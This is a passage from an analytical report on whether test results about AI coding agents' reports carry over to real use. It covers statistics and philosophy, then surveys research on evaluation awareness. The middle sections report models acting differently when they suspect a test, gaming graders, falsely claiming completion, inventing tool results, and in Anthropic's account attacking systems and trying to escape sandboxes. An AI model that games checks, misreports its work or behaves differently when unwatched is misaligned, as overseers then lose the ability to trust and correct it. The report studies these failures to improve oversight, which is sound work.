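The overall reliability of a set of reports is an average over the classes it contains:

overall reliability = (share of class 1 × reliability of class 1) + (share of class 2 × reliability of class 2) + …

Each report belongs to exactly one class, so the shares add up to 1. Of the invented team's 1,000 reports, 90% followed a test run, and the weighted average was 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1%.

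The shares, which engineers call the operational profile, depend on the work that people give the agent. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the failure probability of an image classifier by weighting each possible input by its chance of being the next one in use. By this definition, the same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another.

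Suppose a second team adopts the agent for a project whose tests take hours, and the agent skips them in half its jobs. Overall reliability falls to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 70% = 84.5%, although neither class has become less reliable. The second team can calculate this from the first team's records if it knows how often the agent skips tests in its own project. Software can measure that by counting the logs that lack a test run, and nobody has to check which reports were true.

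Suppose instead that the second team has the old shares, but its project is full of unstable tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next. Only 90% of its reports backed by a test run are true, instead of 99%. Overall reliability is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%, but reweighting the old records still gives 96.1% because the shares haven't changed. We could get 88% from the old rates by pretending that only 62% of the reports followed a test run. The total would then be right by accident, but a developer with a report backed by a run would still use the old figure of 99% instead of 90%.

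Buijsman gives a real example of such a change. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, fraud-detection software treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. Then many honest customers began buying garden equipment, and it stopped being a good sign of fraud. A change of readers can have a similar effect on an agent's reports. If reliability belongs to the system and the person together, as Schmidt and Blatt argue, giving the same reports to less experienced readers can lower it in every class.

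Both kinds of change can happen at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of a model that is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The paper divides the nine-point drop into a part due to Maryland's different mix of cases and a part due to similar cases turning out differently. It measures the second part by comparing the two states only on the kinds of cases that occur in both.

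Whether reweighting can correct for a difference also depends on how finely we classify the reports. The invented team's 70% for untested reports was an average over small and large changes. If the second team makes only large changes, the rate drops to 53%. A team that recorded the size of each change, as well as whether the tests ran, can correct for this because it will see a different mix of small and large changes. If it recorded only whether the tests ran, it will see a lower rate within the untested class, which reweighting can't correct.

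Reweighting also fails when the new work includes something the test never contained. Suppose a fifth of the second team's jobs move data between databases and the rest resemble the first team's jobs. The familiar jobs contribute 0.8 × 96.1% = 76.9%. The database jobs could add between 0 and 20 percentage points, so overall reliability is between 76.9% and 96.9%. For a report on one of the database jobs, the old records alone are consistent with any reliability from 0 to 100%.

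A range can still help someone decide whether to act. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, advise asking whether the action would be justified at every value in the range. Here, a manager who needs at least three in four reports to be true can go ahead, but one who needs nine in ten can't.

### What a clean record supports

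Some tests find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 300 clean tests, p is about 1%. As a check, an agent with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 tests 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the rule to Hanley and give it for series of more than 30 operations. Under the rule, a surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can exclude only complication rates above about 3%.

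The result is an upper limit with 95% confidence. The chance that this agent's error rate is actually below 1% also depends on what we had reason to expect before the test, so it may not be 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that this prior information is especially valuable when no errors have been seen yet, and warns that cautious upper limits can lead to worse decisions later. For example, if one agent makes no errors in 300 tests and another makes 15 in 3,000, their upper limits are about 1% and 0.8%. A buyer who compares the limits will choose the second agent, even though the first may well be more accurate.

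The tests also have to be independent. If someone made the 300 test jobs by changing the names in ten original jobs, and the agent treats all copies of a job alike, the 300 jobs count as only ten tests, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated, a clean record can even undermine an assessor's confidence. The record may be clean because the software is good, or because the tests were so similar that passing one nearly guaranteed passing the next. The assessor needs other evidence to rule out the second explanation.

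Even with 300 independent tests, the 1% limit holds only for jobs that come from the same source in the same proportions. If 10% of the tested reports lacked a test run, there were only about 30 of them, and their error rate could be as high as 10%. In a new use where half the reports lack a test run, the overall error rate could be 5% without contradicting the test results. In general, the limit must be multiplied by the largest increase in any one kind of job's share, which here is fivefold. For a kind of job that was missing from the test, the results give no limit on the error rate. The limit also assumes that the agent acts the same way when nobody is testing it, and there is evidence that models sometimes don't.

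### The extrapolator's circle

According to Buijsman's account of local reliability, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable across similar cases. An overseer who wants to use old test results therefore needs a reason to think the new case is similar to the tested ones, and that reason must not already include the answer.

The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this difficulty in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Scientists test on rats whether a substance causes cancer because they can't run the experiment on people. The result is informative only if the substance acts similarly in rats and people. But anyone who already knew how it acts in people wouldn't need the rat experiment. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. The second team has the same problem if the only way to show that its reports are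 as accurate as the first team's is to rerun the tests after every job, because the first team's 1,000 reports then contribute nothing.

One approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that results carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where we know least, because someone who knows little about two populations will know of few differences between them.

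Steel proposes comparing the two processes only at the stages where an important difference is likely. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice, so they needed to know which rodent was the better guide to humans. They compared how all three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all of them, but in the second phase mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide without giving any person aflatoxin.

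An agent also produces its report in stages. The agent starts the tests, the testing program prints a result, the agent receives that output, and the agent writes a sentence about it. A new project could differ at the third stage if its tests print thousands of lines and the software that passes the output to the agent cuts off the end, where the failures are listed. The second team can check a handful of logs for this without determining whether any report was true.

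*What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) argues that the extrapolator's circle is usually a matter of degree, and renames it the extrapolator's bind. Extra evidence about the new population can make the original study almost, but not entirely, redundant. Khosrowi counts an extrapolation as successful only if its conclusion answers the question, has enough support and is accurate, and the original evidence still makes a difference to that conclusion.

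A small fresh sample can meet this last requirement. If the second team checks 30 of its own reports that followed a test run, and all are true, the sample by itself shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. But it also helps show whether the first team's rate has carried over. The chance of 30 true reports in a row is 74% if reliability is still 99%, 40% if it has dropped to 97%, and 4% if it has dropped to 90%. So the fresh sample makes a large drop unlikely but leaves a drop to 97% possible, and the old record is still the reason for expecting 99% rather than, say, 95%.

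### Reasons to carry a result over

Knowing what produces a rate gives some reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. A report that repeats a logged test result can be wrong in only a few ways, and none of them depends on whether the program handles invoices or hotel bookings. But a report made without running a test is true only if the code happens to pass, which depends on how hard the job was. The first team's 99% for reports with a logged test should therefore carry over to other work better than its 70% for reports without one.

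Testing many kinds of job gives some evidence about untested kinds. A tester might pick 60 kinds of job at random from a long list, check many reports on each, and find that reliability is above 95% for all 60. The zero-error rule applies to kinds of job as well as to single reports, so the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% (3 ÷ 60) of the kinds on the list fall below that standard. Six thousand reports on one kind of job would show almost nothing about the others. The overseer still has to judge whether moving a database belongs on such a list, but that is easier than guessing how reliable the agent's reports on that job are.

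When rates are similar across many classes, changing the mix of classes has little effect on the overall rate. If every class is between 97% and 99% reliable, so is any mixture of them. Similar rates across projects that differ in language, size and age also suggest that these differences have little effect on accuracy.

Discarding old results also loses useful evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the common practice of either reusing such evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through a city's autumn and winter without a failure and now has to drive there in spring and summer. They assume 90% confidence that the new season is no worse than the old one, because hazardous conditions make up 9% of driving situations in spring and summer, compared with 14% in autumn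 and winter. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000.

Many prior beliefs fit these assumptions, and the method uses whichever is least favourable to the car. After 200 clean situations in the new season, confidence that the car fails at most once in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean situations from the old season raises it to 89.9%. That is about as much as 120 new situations would add, though the figure depends on the assumptions, and each further old situation adds less. The method keeps the car's software fixed, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. This is a serious limitation when applying the method to agents, because a company can replace an agent's underlying model at any time.

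### Reasons not to

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain that the statistical theory linking test accuracy to future accuracy gives no guarantee when new cases come from a different distribution. Researchers can only test how a model performs under various changes. One danger is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. For example, a model meant to recognise a disease in medical images may instead use notes written in the margins.

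Shortcuts can make a set of tests less varied than it looks. Mukundan and colleagues point out that randomly dividing one dataset into training and test cases can leave the same misleading pattern in both. An agent might treat short test output as a sign of success. It could report accurately on all 60 kinds of job if they used the same testing program, then report success wrongly when another program prints only a brief error.

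Scores can also drop when the new cases seem almost identical to the old. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, by imitating the original collection method. Image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the photographs were collected, rather than to researchers having spent years adapting their models to the old test set, because newer and more accurate models lost less. Image classifiers aren't coding agents, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent's score will stay the same on another company's code.

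The models' ranking did hold, both on the rebuilt set and on several other image collections. An overseer choosing between two agents can't count on that, because a ranking can reverse when the mix of reports with and without a test run changes. A rival agent's reports might be 95% reliable with a run and 85% reliable without one. The invented team's agent would then lead by 96.1% to 94% if 10% of reports lacked a run, but the rival would lead by 90% to 84.5% if half did.

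A good score can change how an agent is used, because developers who find its reports accurate on small repairs may start giving it large ones. Steel describes a similar effect of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village, which allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But farmers now had to harvest the first crop quickly to make room for the second, so landowners rented harvesting machines instead of hiring labourers, whose wages suffered. An account of the village that was accurate before the project would not have been accurate afterwards.

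Some differences also go unrecorded. Mukundan and colleagues note that a job applicant can resemble past employees in everything an employer records and still differ in circumstances nobody wrote down. Likewise, the second team's jobs could match the first team's in size, language and test runs, but an earlier agent may have written most of the second team's tests and made them too easy to pass. A report that all tests pass would be just as reliable there, but weaker evidence that the program works.

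These objections are strongest against applying a single overall score to a new setting, and weakest against applying a rate whose cause we understand and can check there.

### Evidence for each kind of inference

| Conclusion about the new use | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is the same for more jobs from the same source | The tester chose independent jobs at random, and nobody tuned the agent on them | Many test jobs are copies of a few originals |
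| The overall rate follows from the new mix | The new team has counted its shares, and the rate in each class is steady across projects | The rate varies with something nobody recorded |
| The rate within a class has not changed | The stages that produce a report match, and a small fresh sample agrees | Unstable tests, cut-off output or a new model |
| Reports on a new kind of job are reliable | Rates were high across many varied kinds of job, and the same mechanism is at work | The tested jobs share a feature that the new one lacks |
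| One agent will still report more accurately than another | It leads in every class, and both agents run the tests equally often | It leads in some classes and trails in others |

Even the first conclusion depends on the cases being independent draws from one source, and Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that no direct test can show this. So the overseer has to find out how the tester chose the jobs. For example, a tester who picked the first 300 jobs that ran without technical trouble would have left out the jobs in which the tests failed to start.

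## Do agents act and report in use as they do in tests?

An overseer who applies a test result to real work assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The agent's reports can become less reliable if it does the work differently or describes the same work less accurately.

Most research that compares tests with real use measures agents' actions. It can show that an agent skips more checks in real use, but not that the agent is less open about skipping them.

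### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. Different ways of measuring it can give very different results for the same model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. First, they showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Second, they searched the reasoning text for statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, they searched the same text for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee the work.

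| Share of transcripts | Real conversations | SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning text mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning text considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 29% | 62% |

Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. When asked, the model could nearly always recognise a test, mostly from its format, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. It mentioned being tested much less often when it wasn't asked.

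*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's measure, which uses the model's internal activity. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit with tools that turn some of this activity into readable form, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the audited model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

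The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 43%, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it, and the two organisations used different tests.

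cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, in either direction or size. An agent that expects a grade may run tests it would otherwise have skipped. It may also decide that nothing in an evaluation matters, and skip tests it would otherwise have run. Both transcripts could score 6. If equally many choices went each way, the agent would skip tests as often as if it had noticed nothing.

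Overseers therefore need to know whether a model behaves the same when it thinks it is in a test as when it doesn't, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. A model could suspect a test 96% of the time and still be invariant. Invariance would be a better goal for developers than a model that never suspects a test, which may be hard to produce. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which researchers had removed every training example that mentioned being in a test. The model still mentioned being in a test more often as training went on.

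### What the awareness changes

To measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary the awareness and keep the task the same. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes an experiment in which researchers located activity linked to test awareness in several open reasoning models, then strengthened or weakened it. The models' safety-related behaviour changed significantly, in ways that differed between models, so an overseer can't correct test results by a standard amount.

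A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

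Besides these figures on actions, peralice noticed a problem with Fable 5.2's reports. On most tasks in a larger set, the model had cheated in almost none of its attempts. The grader had correctly flagged a few attempts, but the flags looked like mistakes because the model had described its solution as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered to what the solution did. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 makes false or inflated claims about as often as Opus 5.5, although it cheats much less on tasks built as traps. If that is right, an agent's actions in recognisable tests can improve without its reports becoming more accurate.

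*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a difference in the opposite direction. It compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models behaved less safely in the evaluations, so a company that relied on these tests would have thought its agents less safe than they were. This comparison also covers only what agents did, not what they reported.

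The models that most often misidentified what an evaluation was testing had the largest gaps. Hsu and Arnesen then told models only that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's real objective or a wrong one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. For example, an agent that meets a locked folder might look for a way around the lock if it thinks the test is about persistence, but stop if it thinks the test is about caution.

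This may explain why one added sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. peralice's line named a benchmark and gave a good hint about its objective, since a benchmark that measures "agent behaviour" probably tests for cheating. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this is only a possible explanation. It does suggest asking, for any test of reporting, whether the agent thought it was being graded on its code or on its honesty.

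### Audits that gave no warning

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 assessment that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed when they attacked real systems. The attacks happened during hacking tests, so the audits did not predict behaviour even in another evaluation. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

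The audits may have picked up a faint sign of the model's misalignment. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the difference was no larger than the variation between earlier training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the released model's unusual misalignment.

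Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that reproduced the conditions of the incidents, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving someone or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models.

The company doesn't treat these percentages as predictions. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work creates such conditions. In every run with severe harm, the model also treated the environment, or the people and organisations in it, as fake in its reasoning text. It was right about this in the replication, although it had been wrong in the original incidents. A model that would never harm anyone it thought was real could therefore do as badly in this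 test as one that always finds an excuse to cause harm.

Results also varied with the scenario. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs on ordinary coding and data tasks. In a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, no released model that Anthropic tested, including Mythos 5, attacked the simulated company. The same set of experiments can therefore give a rate of 82%, 59% or 0% for how often Mythos 5 does harm under pressure, and anyone using these figures has to decide which scenario is most like the case at hand.

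Anthropic also tried more realistic conditions by resampling the original incident transcripts with newer models. Opus 5 never continued the attack from the chosen point in Mythos 5's transcript, but almost always did from the chosen point in the internal research model's transcript. The company warns that these rates don't reliably indicate what the models would do from the beginning, because each model was continuing another model's actions and had only one turn.

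The replications are still useful for checking whether a known fault has become rarer. They are much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has seen yet, because Anthropic designed them after it knew what had gone wrong.

### Working for the grader

Tests can also mislead when an agent does exactly what they check. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment with two coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild a data table in a different programming framework, as a reusable library (code that other programs can call). A hidden set of 222 automated tests operated the finished table in a web browser. The experiment had 18 runs under three conditions, which differed in whether the agents could use the hidden tests' results as they worked.

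Without those results, the agents produced an unfinished library, and their scores reflected this. With them, the agents got nearly perfect scores, but the library was missing or unused. The agents had put the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page that the tests opened. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the library separately and by running a no-op ablation, which replaces a piece of code with something that does nothing to see whether the result changes.

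Passing the 222 tests showed that the table on the demonstration page worked, but not that another program could use the library, which was the point of the request. An agent could have accurately reported "All 222 tests pass" and still left a developer wrongly believing that the library was ready. The study measured what the agents delivered, not what they reported. Its 18 runs of one task show that the tests can pass when the library isn't ready, but not how often this happens.

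Training may encourage agents to work this way. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

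The experiment did not measure the accuracy of reports, but it suggests how their accuracy could differ between tests and use. Software can rerun the tests after a training task and penalise a false "All tests pass." It can't easily check "The credit notes work the same way" or "This approach will be easier to maintain." If the grader rewards reports that sound complete, an agent that tries to please it will learn to report test results carefully and everything else optimistically. A later evaluation will probably also concentrate on checkable claims and find them accurate. An agent that can tell when nobody will rerun the tests might become careless about test results too.

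This is an inference, and it would fail if training made accurate reporting a general habit. But some evidence suggests that models notice what a grader will check. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. A classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of those, the model reasoned along the lines of "the tests won't check this." In one example, it recognised that force-quitting a program was technically a violation, but noted that only the file's final state would be graded. So the model reasoned this way in roughly one training episode in a hundred, and the share did not grow steadily during training.

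### Predicting misreporting before release

Researchers can compare tests and real use fairly only if they measure both in the same way. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, notes that benchmarks usually compare an agent's result with a known correct answer, whereas companies running live services have no such answer and use a reviewing model to judge the transcript. Im applied both methods to 2,160 simulated customer-service jobs. The reviewing model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when run again, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of jobs. In 11 jobs the agent made a forbidden change to a database, and the reviewing model passed at least 10 of them. An agent could therefore get very different scores in a test and in a live service even if it behaved identically in both.

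Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same graders before and after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying information removed. They cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Model graders then counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once OpenAI had released the new model, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way.

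These simulated conversations didn't look like tests to GPT-5.2. When asked directly, it classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of conventional tests.

The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts analysed here after the model's release but before they looked at the real results. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the six kinds of misbehaviour closest to misreporting. The last column gives the observed rate for GPT-5.2, the model before GPT-5.4.

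| What the model did | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it had completed a task when it hadn't | 281 | 259 | 256 |
| Misstated or invented a tool's results | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Presented uncertain information as certain | 339 | 247 | 244 |
| Stated as true what its reasoning text indicated was not | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Said it was working in the background when it wasn't | 12 | 8 | 16 |
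| Used a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 2 | 35 | 11 |

The forecast for false claims of completion was within 9% of the observed rate, but that rate had hardly changed since the previous model, and assuming no change would have been more accurate. The forecast for invented tool results is better evidence, because that rate more than tripled between the two models and the simulation still predicted it to within about 5%.

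The browser trick was 21 times as common as the method predicted, and false statements of fact were 2.5 times as common. The method was more accurate than an assumption of no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates had changed substantially. Among the 11 kinds whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer than the assumption of no change for 8.

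To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, so that the requests were identical to those in real use. Most of the largest errors remained. They came from differences between the simulated and real software, such as how the tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the real software perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An overseer who checks only whether the test jobs resemble real jobs may therefore miss a bigger problem, the differences between the test's tools and the real ones.

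The same grader was used for both the forecast and the observed rate, so the two can agree even if both are wrong. If the grader misses half of all false claims of completion in both sets of conversations, both rates will be half the true rate. The study shows that a developer can predict how often its grader will flag misreporting, but estimating how often the model misreports also requires knowing how accurate the grader is.

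The observed rate of false completion claims was about 0.26% of replies, well below the roughly 2% of real coding sessions in which Transluce found severe overselling. A chat reply is much shorter than a coding session, and Williams and colleagues left conversations from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, out of these forecasts.

### From chat to coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because each action depends on files, services and earlier actions. Researchers can't run an unreleased model on the original systems to see whether it damages them. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the results of the agent's actions in about 120,000 Codex jobs by OpenAI employees. This second model had a copy of the code as it was at the time of the job, the original log, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

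They then showed a reviewing model one real and one simulated continuation of the same job and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help. When GPT-5.4 repeated jobs it had originally done, it also misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. This is encouraging, but forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder because the model may take actions unlike any in the original log. The researchers made such forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not report how they turned out.

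Outsiders' forecasts are less accurate, because only the developer has the private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the chat forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, which include false claims of completion and invented tool results, as for the rest. An outside evaluator with old chat data can therefore learn a fair amount about offensive content, but much less about whether an agent reports its work accurately.

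Another piece of evidence that tests can carry over to real use concerns actions. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations. The company found that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, which shouldn't have happened if the two were unrelated. But OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the evaluations predicted.

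A software team could apply the same method to reports. Before switching to a new version of its agent, the invoice team could take 200 past requests, restore the code as it was before each one, and have the new version redo the jobs. The team could then run the tests itself and count how many reports of "All tests pass" were true. It wouldn't need a reviewing model to check this claim, and the agent would see ordinary requests from real users instead of exam questions. The tests would have to start, fail and time out as they do in the team's real environment, because most of the largest errors in OpenAI's study arose in this area.

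## When may an overseer act on a report without checking it?

Suppose the invoice team knows from experience that 2% of its agent's reports on routine jobs are false. The agent reports that it has corrected a spelling mistake at the foot of the invoices. Later it reports that it has copied the customer database to a new server, and the developer is about to delete the original. Both reports are true, and each had a 2% chance of being false. Most developers would send out the invoices without checking the correction, but few would delete the original database without first checking the copy.

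The difference can't come from how likely the reports are to be true. It may not come from what the developer knows either. People sometimes act reasonably without knowledge, as when someone restarts a frozen computer because it will probably help. Perhaps they can also know something and still be foolish to act on it.

### The cost of checking

A simple rule from decision theory explains the two cases. A check is worth making when

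chance of error × loss if nobody catches the error > cost of the check

Suppose the developer's time costs $60 an hour, so looking at an invoice for two minutes costs $2. If the spelling is still wrong, someone will notice later and correct it at a cost of $4. The chance of that is 2%, so the expected loss from not checking is 0.02 × $4, or 8 cents. That is less than the $2 cost of the check, so the check isn't worth making.

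Restoring the copied database and comparing it with the original takes two hours, or $120. Losing the customer data would cost $200,000. At a 2% chance of that loss, the expected loss is $4,000, more than the $120 check, so the developer should check.

Checking is worth its cost when the error rate is higher than the cost of the check divided by the possible loss. That threshold is 50% for the spelling fix ($2 ÷ $4) and 0.06% for the database ($120 ÷ $200,000).

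The rule assumes that the check finds every error and that finding one prevents the whole loss. If a check finds only half the errors, we have to halve the left-hand side. If the agent deletes the old database before it reports, a check comes too late to prevent the loss, so the developer needs to approve the deletion beforehand.

Such approvals might not interrupt developers often. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted only about one hard-to-undo command for every five logged sessions, though their count would miss a deletion inside a script the agent wrote.

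### When the reference class changes the decision

The 2% in these examples hides the choice of a reference class. That choice matters for the large untested change to the invoice code, which the agent reported with "All tests pass." Suppose a false report would cost $500 in corrected invoices, and rerunning the tests costs $20. Checking then pays if the error rate is above 4%. The invented team's 1,000 past reports give these answers:

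| Past reports counted | Share false | Expected loss | Rerun the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 3.9% | $19.50 | No |
| Test run in the log | 1% | $5 | No |
| No test run in the log | 30% | $150 | Yes |
| No test run, small change | 5% | $25 | Yes |
| No test run, large change | 47% | $233 | Yes |

A developer who counts all past reports will accept tonight's change, but one who counts only the untested reports will rerun the tests. The choice of rate doesn't affect the decision about the spelling fix or the database, because all five rates lie between 0.06% and 50%. To decide what to do, an overseer needs to settle the reference class only when the plausible rates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

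Even then, a cheap check may settle it. Suppose opening the log costs $1. If the developer accepts every report, errors cost an average of $19.50 per report, and if the developer reruns the tests every time, the checks cost $20. If the developer opens every log and reruns the tests only when the log contains no test run, the average cost is

$1 + (10% × $20) + (90% × 1% × $500) = $7.50

The last term is the loss from unstable tests, which this policy doesn't catch.

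### Do high stakes make knowledge harder to have?

The cost rule tells the developer to examine the copied database. It leaves open whether the developer already knew that the copy was complete.

Jason Stanley argues in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that what is at stake for a person can affect what they know. In his best-known example, Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday and sees long queues. She remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she decides to come back on Saturday. If nothing depends on when she deposits her money, she seems to know that the bank will be open. If she has a large bill coming due and almost nothing in her account, Stanley thinks she doesn't know this, even though her memory is just as good and the bank will be open.

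Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath's example in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002) is closer to an overseer's position because it involves relying on what someone else says. A traveller in Boston hears from another passenger that a train makes all the small stops, including Foxboro. The traveller can rely on this if merely curious, but should also ask someone else if their career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly.

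Fantl and McGrath argue that if you know something, it is well enough supported for you to act on it. If the copy is complete, deleting the old database at once is the best choice, since it saves $120. On this principle, a developer who knows that the copy is complete may therefore delete the old database at once. But deleting it at once would be irrational, so by their argument the developer doesn't know that the copy is complete.

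On the traditional view, whether a belief is knowledge depends only on things connected with its truth, such as evidence and reliability. Defenders of this view reject the principle. In Jessica Brown's example, a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning knows which kidney is diseased, but should still read the notes before operating because removing the wrong kidney would be terrible. Defenders of the traditional view then have to explain why it sounds odd to say "I know the copy is complete, but I'd better check." One explanation is that saying "I know" usually suggests that no more checking is needed, so the sentence can sound odd even when it is true.

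On both views, the developer can know that the spelling is right without looking, if 98% is reliable enough and the agent really made the correction. Stanley, Fantl and McGrath would deny that the developer knows the database copy is complete before checking it. A traditionalist who thinks the developer knows about the spelling can say the same about the copy, if the evidence is equally good, but will add that the developer shouldn't act on that knowledge yet. The two sides therefore agree about what to do, but disagree about whether the developer could truthfully tell the team, before checking, "I know the copy is complete."

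Making knowledge depend on stakes has some strange results. Suppose the developer discovers that a colleague has kept another backup of the old database. This is no evidence that the agent copied the data correctly, but it lowers the stakes, so the developer may now know that the copy is correct. A passer-by with nothing to lose who read the same report might have known this all along.

A reliabilist could adopt the idea by requiring a more reliable process when more is at stake, since Goldman left the required ratio vague. But the break-even rates can't be the whole standard. They would require 99.94% reliability for the database and only 50% for the spelling fix, and nobody would call a belief knowledge if its source was right half the time. Stakes could at most raise the standard above some ordinary minimum.

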